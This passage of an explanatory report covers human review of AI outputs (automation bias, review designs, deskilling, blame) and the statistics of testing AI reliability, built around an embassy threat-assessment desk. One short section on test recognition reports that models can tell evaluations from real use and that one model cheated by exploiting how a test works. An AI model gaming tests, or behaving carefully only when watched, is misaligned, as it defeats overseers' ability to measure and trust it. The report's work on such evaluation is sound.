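In the last row, the review nearly triples the number of errors. It may still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer adds are much less harmful than the ones she removes. Correcting a wrong "file" may save lives, while wrongly changing "file" to "act" causes the desk some trouble.

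A recent experiment lets us put real values into the formula. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a retrieval system running on the Llama-4 Scout model, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

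The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Viewed as reviewers of CORA, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors, about a third, and ended up wrong on 67 of the 644 answers it got right, about a tenth. CORA improved the physicians' accuracy, but their review would have raised its error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%. These were mostly exam-style questions, and people who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it, so a reviewer in a clinic might do better or worse.

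### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers also use the term overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as a behaviour, separate from the feeling of trust. For example, an officer who doubts an assessment but signs it because ten more are waiting has still relied on it.

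The clearest estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists judged 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

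The radiologists thought they were using an ordinary image classifier, whereas a language model can also produce arguments for its answer. Training people to be wary doesn't seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the real recommendations, and the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

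Doctors given the unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If scores in the other three were unaffected, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

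Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Citations may even make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did.

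Those numbers are small, and the supportive citations were not randomly assigned. A physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in a source. Still, a desk that attaches sources to every claim should expect some reviewers to treat a relevant-looking source as proof. The desk could ask reviewers to read the cited passage and write down what it shows before they see the tool's claim.

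*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial. The AI showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm, in which the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong, and only the second figure reflects how well the reviewers did.

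*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations in which the researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content, but it could also mean they paid it little attention.

There is much less evidence about security staff. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) is probably the closest large experiment. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security scenario. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so an agency would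 still have to test its own analysts.

### Good advice that reviewers leave out

Reviewers can also rely too little on a tool. A later revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases based on real requests to specialists. They did two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

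Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Some physicians never used the chatbot, and those who did exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it on average. In the transcripts, the chatbot made many suitable recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers. Writing style may explain part of the gap, because the automatic marker often counted an action as missing if the physician had only implied it.

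In the same study, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' advice. Omissions are hard to catch by reading a plan for mistakes, because a plan that leaves out an urgent test can still look sound. A reviewer at the embassy desk would be more likely to catch them if she listed what an assessment should cover before opening the tool's version.

### People with AI against the better of the two

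*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of older research, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a small correction for sample size.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
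|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

The last two rows are the most useful. In one set of experiments, an AI system was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate. Together they were 69% accurate. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

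There are fair objections to applying this to a modern judgement tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate the leading language models, mostly used classifiers, and had very mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies and attributes the poor result to experiments that gave people little help in learning to work with the AI. If that is right, the embassy desk is likely to have the same problem, because it rarely finds out whether an assessment was correct.

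Newer evidence is mostly consistent with the original finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find and pool studies of generative AI, covers almost entirely different research. It also found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. As models improve, AI alone will beat people alone on more tasks, which is the situation where adding a person did the most harm.

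This finding doesn't settle whether a high-consequence decision needs a reviewer. Most of these experiments count ordinary and disastrous mistakes equally, but a reviewer may be there mainly to stop the disastrous ones. The comparison also assumes that somebody knows whether the person or the AI is better, and for an assessment of a militia's plans, the desk often doesn't. But the finding does rule out the common assumption that adding a person can only help.

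### Comparing ways to review

A desk can change the order of work with little effort. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did far better than the doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this odd result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

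Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and criticised both. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's analysis first or to give their own first. Doctors who gave their own first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

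Judging first took 688 seconds per case, and seeing the AI first took 631. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, judging first took 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than seeing the AI first. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may also come from looking at a case twice, since no group took a second look without AI.

This seems to favour letting the AI go first, but the trial contained no planted errors. Following a tool that scores 87% works well except when the tool is badly wrong, and the trial wasn't designed to show which order protects people in those cases. Having the person judge first also has the advantage of leaving a record of what they thought before the tool could influence them. If the analyst marks a report "act" and the tool marks it "file", the desk has two opinions to compare.

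The person's and the AI's answers are separate opinions only if each is produced without access to the other. In the judge-first group, the doctors pasted their answers into the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of those cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI was repeating much of what the doctors had typed in. A desk can prevent this by running the tool before the analyst starts and hiding its answer from her until she finishes.

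Other designs have less evidence behind them, at least for generative AI.

| Design | Evidence of benefit | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Person judges, then sees the AI's answer | 75% to 82% in Everett and colleagues' trial | A full unaided judgement each time |
| AI criticises a person's draft | Part of the same trial, but not tested separately | A full draft, plus time to answer the criticism |
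| Warning beside doubtful answers | 7.6 points in a trial with planted errors | Seconds for the reader, and extra computing |
| Known errors planted among real cases | Little with generative AI | 2% more reading if there is one for every 50 reports |
| Two separate reviewers | Little with generative AI | Twice the reviewing time |
| Limit on cases per reviewer | Little with generative AI | More staff, or some cases left unreviewed |

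An AI critic can't save much time, because a person has already done the work. Its advantage is that if it misses something, the draft is no worse than before, provided the writer rejects its bad suggestions. A desk could also give people and AI separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had fixed such a division beforehand, and the average gain across them could be due to chance.

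The figure for warnings comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average from three models of different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

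The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. Models often make the same natural errors, so other models can probably spot an error that a researcher planted more easily than one that a model made. A green light on a shared error could make the reviewer less careful than no light would.

Planted errors can be more useful if the desk makes them a permanent part of the work. Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. If the embassy desk planted one known error for every 50 real reports, its reviewers would see 240 a year. If they caught 144, the desk would know that their catch rate was about 60%, give or take six points, without waiting for an attack. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. The software also has to remove every planted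 error before anybody acts on it.

If 5% of cases are wrong and two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors, only 0.8% of cases stay wrong, provided the reviewers' misses are independent. If a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects both, about 0.9% stay wrong. The rate will be much higher if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the report, because each may then rely on the other to read it carefully.

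A limit on how many items each person reviews protects the time that all the other designs assume. American rules let a laboratory technologist examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides by hand in a day. The embassy desk gets about 33 reports a day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes 11 hours, which is more than one analyst can work in a shift. Once the desk reaches its limit, it should record the remaining reports as unreviewed, even though analysts will be tempted to spend five minutes on each and approve them all.

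### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers who rarely judge cases themselves may get worse at it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on a screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. The share of these examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

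Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the decline of mental arithmetic, which few people mourn, is a poor guide to the effects of language models, because calculators are almost always right and replace one narrow skill. Language models are less reliable and can replace reading, writing and weighing evidence all at once, and a person needs those skills to notice that the model is wrong.

At the desk, a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 40% would raise the remaining errors from 2% to 3%. That may be tolerable, but the loss of skill would matter more when the tool fails and the desk has to rely on analysts who haven't assessed a raw report for a year. Recruits who have only corrected a machine's drafts may never acquire the skill.

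The desk can reserve a random tenth of its reports for analysts to judge without the tool. This takes some time, but it gives them practice and shows how good they are. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators for a similar reason. If analysts judged every report before seeing the tool's answer, they would practise the skill each time, so a desk that has time for this needs no separate practice.

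### Whether review mainly moves the blame

A harsher objection is that organisations add a reviewer to have somebody to blame. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame to protect the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

The Uber crash in Arizona fits this description fairly well. The company had put a driver behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, and she was looking at her phone when the car hit a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when a machine does the driving.

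The objection is strongest when a reviewer has no real chance to check the report. If she has 30 seconds per report, sees only the tool's summary and has to explain every refusal to her boss, her signature is not evidence of the report's quality. Laws that require human oversight can make this worse if inspectors check only for a signature. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) argues that AI companies do something similar when they market their products as authoritative but disclaim legal responsibility for the products' failures.

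However, removing the reviewer wouldn't make the company or the agency accept the blame, and someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to look closely at it. A better remedy is to hold whoever sets the workload accountable for it. If a manager decides that one analyst will review 100 reports a day, the manager should answer for the errors a person can be expected to miss at that speed. An outsider can also ask how often reviewers reject an output. If a desk's reviewers have approved 12,000 reports in a row, either the tool made no errors or the review isn't catching them.

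### Reliable but not trustworthy

Some philosophers think there is a deeper reason to keep checking. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is usually right but denies that anyone should trust it as a source of information. He argues separately against each of the two kinds of trust people might place in it.

The first kind is trust in a person, where you expect at least that the person believes what they tell you. Pritchard imagines a science teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she says, but they would feel betrayed if they found out. In Pritchard's view, a language model doesn't understand its own output and so can't believe it, so it is a mistake to trust it as you would a person.

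The second kind is trust in an object, such as a parachute. Pritchard says that this requires safety, which for him, unlike for engineers, means that the thing could not easily fail. A parachute that opens 99% of the time may still be unsafe if it nearly fails on every jump. Knowledge also requires safety, he argues. You can know that your lottery ticket has lost from a respected newspaper's report of the result, but not from the long odds against winning. Pritchard thinks that AI resembles the odds, because its made-up answers show that it is indifferent to truth and could easily have given a false answer even when it gave a true one.

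A related argument, which Pritchard doesn't rely on, is that a machine can't answer for what it says. An analyst who vouches for an informant has a reason to be careful, because she can lose her reputation if he turns out to be a fraud. A model has nothing comparable to lose. The obvious reply is that nobody expects a thermometer to answer for its readings, and the hospital that bought it can do so as long as it has tested the thermometer.

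A desk can accept Pritchard's point about belief without changing much, since it needs correct assessments and has no use for feeling betrayed. His argument about safety matters more, but there is a reply based on probability. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that a failure couldn't easily happen, not because the main one is unreliable. But the reserve also makes a fatal failure less probable. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently, both fail once in 10,000. It is hard to see what "could easily fail" adds once we know the right probability for that jump.

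Perhaps it adds a warning about other jumps. A parachute that barely opens in calm weather will probably fail more often in a storm, so its 99% record doesn't carry over to storms. A desk can look for the fragility Pritchard describes by rewording reports and checking whether the tool's answers change.

Pritchard's claim that models are indifferent to truth also looks too strong. For one of his examples, in which small changes to an image's pixels mislead the AI, he cites a 2019 study of image classifiers, which are not generative. In the Princeton tests, the models' stated confidence separated their successes from their failures better than chance, though often not by much. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the guessing to how developers score their models, a practice they can change. Pritchard accepts that future systems could become trustworthy if somebody fixed what makes the present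 ones unsafe.

He also accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they have independent support for its output, so the quality of the review is decisive. An officer who checks the tool's claim against the manifest may come to know what the ship is carrying. If he instead approves the claim because it reads well, he and everyone who relies on his signature are depending on the tool's output alone.

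## How much testing a reliability claim needs

An officer who relies on a tool's output alone needs a measurement of how often it fails on reports like the one in front of him. If the embassy desk runs its tool on 3,000 old reports and finds no mistakes, the result supports at most a claim that the tool fails less than about once in 1,000 reports. It supports a much weaker claim if the old reports differ from new ones or the people marking the answers miss some mistakes.

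### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. In debug testing, testers pick hard, unusual or suspicious cases to try to make a system fail, so that engineers can correct it. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service and ask whether the evidence supports a particular claim about how often it will fail. He compares the two to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes a pupil repeat the manoeuvres she finds hardest, while an examiner wants to know how she drives on ordinary roads. If she fails half her attempts at parking, the instructor learns what to work on, but that failure rate doesn't show how often she would crash on ordinary journeys.

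The share of a hard benchmark that a model gets wrong depends on how hard the designers made the tasks, so it may not match how often the model is wrong in use. The faults the benchmark exposes may also rarely cause trouble in use. One third of the IBM software faults mentioned in the first section, for example, each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

One set of tests can serve both purposes if the testers correct for how they chose the cases. For example, the desk could test its tool on 1,000 ordinary reports and 1,000 known deceptions, then weight the results by how often each kind comes up in actual use.

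| | Wrong in tests | Share of reports in a quiet month | Share in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports | 2 of 1,000 | 99% | 80% |
| Deceptions | 50 of 1,000 | 1% | 20% |
| Estimated failure rate | | 0.25% | 1.2% |

The raw error rate of 2.6% (52 wrong out of 2,000) is far above the rate for a quiet month and double the rate for the crisis. But the deceptions gave the engineers 50 failures to study. Weighting can't correct for a kind of report that the testers left out entirely.

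### What a clean run supports

If a tool fails on each report with probability p, and its failures are independent, the chance that it handles n reports without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper limit on p, the desk looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is almost exactly 1 in 1,000.

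If one of the tests fails, the desk has to use the chance of seeing at most one failure, which is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Setting that to 5% and solving for n, the number of tests, gives a larger number than if none had failed.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
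| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

The desk should choose its rule before it starts testing. If it plans 3,000 tests, sees a failure, and only then decides to run 1,740 more, it gives a bad tool a second chance to pass, and the real confidence is below 95%. Trying several tools has a similar effect. A tool with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 reports has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If the desk tries 20 such tools, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

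A good tool can also fail the test. One that errs on average once in 3,000 reports has a third of the permitted error rate, but a 37% chance of completing the test without an error. To be reasonably sure of passing, a supplier needs a tool with about a tenth of the error rate it wants to demonstrate, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

In Zhao's invented example, a company will accept a customer-support tool only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The tests give an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%, so the company must reject the tool, although it may well be good enough. Thirteen failures in 720 conversations would produce roughly those figures. At the same failure rate over 1,450 conversations, the upper limit would be just below 2.5%.

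The embassy desk receives too few reports of real attacks to test the model on them alone. In the earlier calculation, the model had to mishandle no more than 1 in 200 such reports. Showing that it meets this limit takes 598 reports with no failures. The desk receives four a year, so collecting enough would take about 150 years. It has to borrow cases from other agencies or write its own, and then show that they resemble the real ones.

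### Tests that differ from real use

A tool can pass every test on an average mix of reports and still have a serious weakness. If 1% of the 3,000 reports were deceptions, the tool has been tested on only 30 of them. Thirty tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate for deceptions. If the tool did fail at that rate and an opponent raised deceptions to 20% of all reports, failures on deceptions alone would produce an overall failure rate of 1.9%. The desk therefore needs enough tests of each important kind of report, which multiplies the total number of tests.

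Testers also tend to write each case once, in good English, although rewording a case can change a model's answer. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt format moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor therefore needs to know which versions of a case people send, and how often they send each one.

Software in general can fail in a case very similar to one it has passed. If a bridge carries a 10-tonne lorry, an engineer can be confident that it will carry a 9-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that nobody can make this kind of inference about programs, because a particular combination of events can trigger a failure when very similar ones do not.

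### Cases that pass or fail together

The formula counts each test as separate evidence. Suppose the desk's 3,000 tests are 300 reports, each worded ten ways. If all ten versions of a report always pass or fail together, the desk has only 300 independent results, which support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The versions usually agree only partly. A rule of thumb from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions and r is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 545 independent tests, which support a claim of roughly one failure in 180. If every test passed, the desk can't estimate the correlation from its own results and has to assume a value.

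Public benchmarks have this problem too, because they often ask several questions about the same passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping could more than triple the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so if grouping triples it, 3,000 questions give only as much precision as about 330 independent ones.

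### Marking the answers

A desk that counts failures has to define failure. An awkward sentence should not count the same as a missed attack, and a single pass mark hides the difference. The scoring rule can change the result even on identical tasks. On a set of 257 short programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% when only its first attempt counted and 49.4% when allowed three. The first figure applies to a user who sees only one answer. The desk can avoid some of this trouble by setting a separate limit for each level of harm, as in its earlier table of errors, and testing each limit on its own.

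The markers also have to recognise the failures. If they miss one in five, a tool that fails on 1 report in 1,000 will appear to fail on 1 in 1,250, and the desk needs about 3,740 clean tests instead of 3,000. That is a fairly small increase, but it assumes that the markers miss failures at random. If they always miss the same kind, such as a reference to a "wedding gift" that means a bomb, no number of tests will reveal it.

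Markers also reject good answers, and these mistakes can outnumber the real failures, as in the earlier expert panel example. The desk can have a senior analyst recheck every rejected answer, which takes little time if there are only about 60 in 3,000. But this won't catch the failures that the markers accepted. To estimate how many they accept, the desk can slip known failures in among the answers they mark.

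Using a model to mark answers makes large tests affordable. But the model may make the same mistakes as the tool, as other models did in the earlier section on checks. Zhao adds that it may favour longer answers. A desk would still need people to mark a sample, including answers that the model accepted.

### Answers the model has seen and tests it recognises

A model's training data may include the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on a popular test of school arithmetic with their scores on new problems written to match it. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones showed little sign of a drop.

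Even an intelligence agency's old secret reports can have this problem, because the events they describe may be famous. A model that has read thousands of news stories about an embassy bombing can give the right answer about a report written the week before the bombing, even if it would have missed the warning at the time. Testers should therefore use events later than the model's training data and switch off web search, which leaves far fewer real attacks to test on.

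Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old. But the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can exploit how a test works.

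If the model is careful only when it detects a test, more tests will not solve the problem. The best protection is to make testing identical to real use. The desk can feed the tool live reports for some months, withhold its answers from the analysts, and compare its answers with theirs afterwards. The model then has no sign that it is being tested, though the reports will still include few real attacks.

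### Starting from what the assessor already believes

The 95% limit means that a tool worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the tool is good enough. To calculate that chance, the desk has to use Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior (how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests) and update it with the results.

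If the desk treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, the chance that the next m reports are free of failures, after n clean tests, is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tool has a 50% chance of handling the next 3,000 reports without one, and a 20% chance of doing so for the 12,000 that arrive in a year. Most buyers who hear "no failures in 3,000 tests" would guess higher chances than these.

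A more confident prior gives a better result from the same tests. Suppose an assessor treats experience with an earlier model as equivalent to 10,000 clean tests. After 300 clean tests of the new model, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 without the earlier experience. Nearly all of the claim depends on the assumption that the new model resembles the old one. That assumption may be reasonable, but the assessor should have to defend it.

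*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by using a range of priors. An assessor might say that a model's success rate is probably between 80% and 90%, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 past tests would give. The paper's method, HIP-LLM, runs the calculation for many priors in that range and reports how far apart the answers are. The answers differ widely when there is little data, but the priors have less influence as test results accumulate.

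The method is hierarchical because it groups related tasks. Results on one kind of programming problem slightly adjust the estimate for another, but not the estimate for reading. This helps when one group has few tests. The method then weights each group by its share of expected use. The researchers tested it on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, with two sets of programming problems and two of reading questions. Every task began in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

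With reading making up 85% of the work, the four models had an estimated chance of about 0.80 to 0.87 of getting the next task right. The chance of ten successes in a row falls to about 25% at 0.87 per task and about 11% at 0.80. These published estimates are hard to reconcile with the paper's table of accuracies, which under the same weighting gives about 0.68 for GPT-4o and about 0.80 or 0.81 for the other three models.

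The same table shows how much a model's success rate can depend on the mix of easier and harder questions. GPT-4o got 90.9% of the easier reading questions right and 55.2% of the harder ones. Its success rate would be about 87% if nine questions in ten were easy, but about 59% if nine in ten were hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate would fall only from 89% to 85%. A user who doesn't know what mix to expect might reasonably prefer Sonnet even if the two models had the same average.

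In a simulation with a known true reliability, HIP-LLM was about as accurate as a much simpler Bayesian model. Its advantage is that it shows how much the reliability estimate depends on the prior and on the expected mix of work. It can't predict that mix, for which the researchers used dataset sizes as a stand-in.

### When one answer affects the next

An analyst who works with a tool all morning in one conversation doesn't restart it for each task. In a follow-up, *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues kept all the reading tasks in one conversation and all the programming tasks in another. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the conversation is always in one of a few unseen states, each with its own success rate, and moves between them at random.

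For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reading tasks, the fitted states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and each typically lasted 16 to 45 tasks. An analyst who used the model during a state with a low success rate would see many errors close together. The estimated chance of 20 successes in a row, across reading and programming, was 0.130 for Claude and 0.146 for GPT-5.2.

In simulated data with strong links between successive tasks, a method that assumed independence gave an uncertainty interval 0.024 wide, while the hidden-state model gave one 0.162 wide. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues take this as a sign that ignoring such links makes people overconfident. That is plausible, but the width alone is weak evidence, because the hidden-state model's interval was nearly as wide, at 0.146, on simulated data with no links. The model's interval also became slightly wider when the researchers shuffled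 Claude's real results, which should destroy most links. On the real reading tasks, a version of the model with three states predicted later results barely better than a version with one. Long conversations may well produce clusters of errors, but this experiment doesn't establish how often.

### Rates too low to demonstrate

Testing alone can in principle support a limit of 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about far stricter requirements, such as aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula for clean tests, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. The requirement can still make sense, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

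An alternative is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control system. Its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. This improvement of less than four times took nearly 12 times as much testing in total. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the system can give confidence that it hasn't.

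They also considered redundant systems and good engineering practice. Combining all these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but they concluded that the claim is still too weak for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They added that engineers can't justify such a claim by running several separately written programs and assuming that they fail independently, because showing independence at such low failure rates would take just as much testing.

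People have drawn opposite lessons from this. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a short look back at the debate, reports that some respected engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, while others use the argument to defend certifying software without any figure. Littlewood and Strigini answer that these camps disagree about which methods lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a question about probability. They also point out that they never proposed the fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that many writers credit to them, because how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

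According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What else can support the claim

The desk can often make a narrower claim. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. It is far easier to show that the tool misses at most 1 in 200 attack reports in two tested languages, with an analyst reading whatever it files, than to show that it is reliable for threat assessment in general.

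Adding a simple guard can reduce the number of tests a reliability claim needs. Suppose 3,000 clean tests support the claim that the model recommends an armed response based on a single report at most 1 time in 1,000. The desk also has its short program that blocks any message without two sources, and engineers who have examined every line are 99% sure that the program has no faults. A wrong message can get out only if the model errs and the program has a fault. If the doubt about the program is unrelated to the model's errors, the chance of this is at most 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 100,000. Supporting that limit by testing the model alone would take 300,000 clean tests.

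This works because a short program might be perfect at its one job. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful design and proof are mainly evidence that a program is perfect, and provide little evidence of how often an imperfect one fails. Nobody can plausibly claim that a language model is perfect, and the desk has no simple program to catch the mistake when the tool wrongly files a report.

Expert judgement can also support a reliability claim, but even small doubts limit how strong that claim can be. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect it to remain part of such arguments, since it is rarely possible to be certain about a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a tool fails less than once in 100,000 reports. If nobody can say how bad the tool would be if the expert were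 wrong, a cautious estimate has to assume it would fail every time. The estimated chance of failure on the next report is then just over 1 in 100, about a thousand times the rate in the expert's claim.

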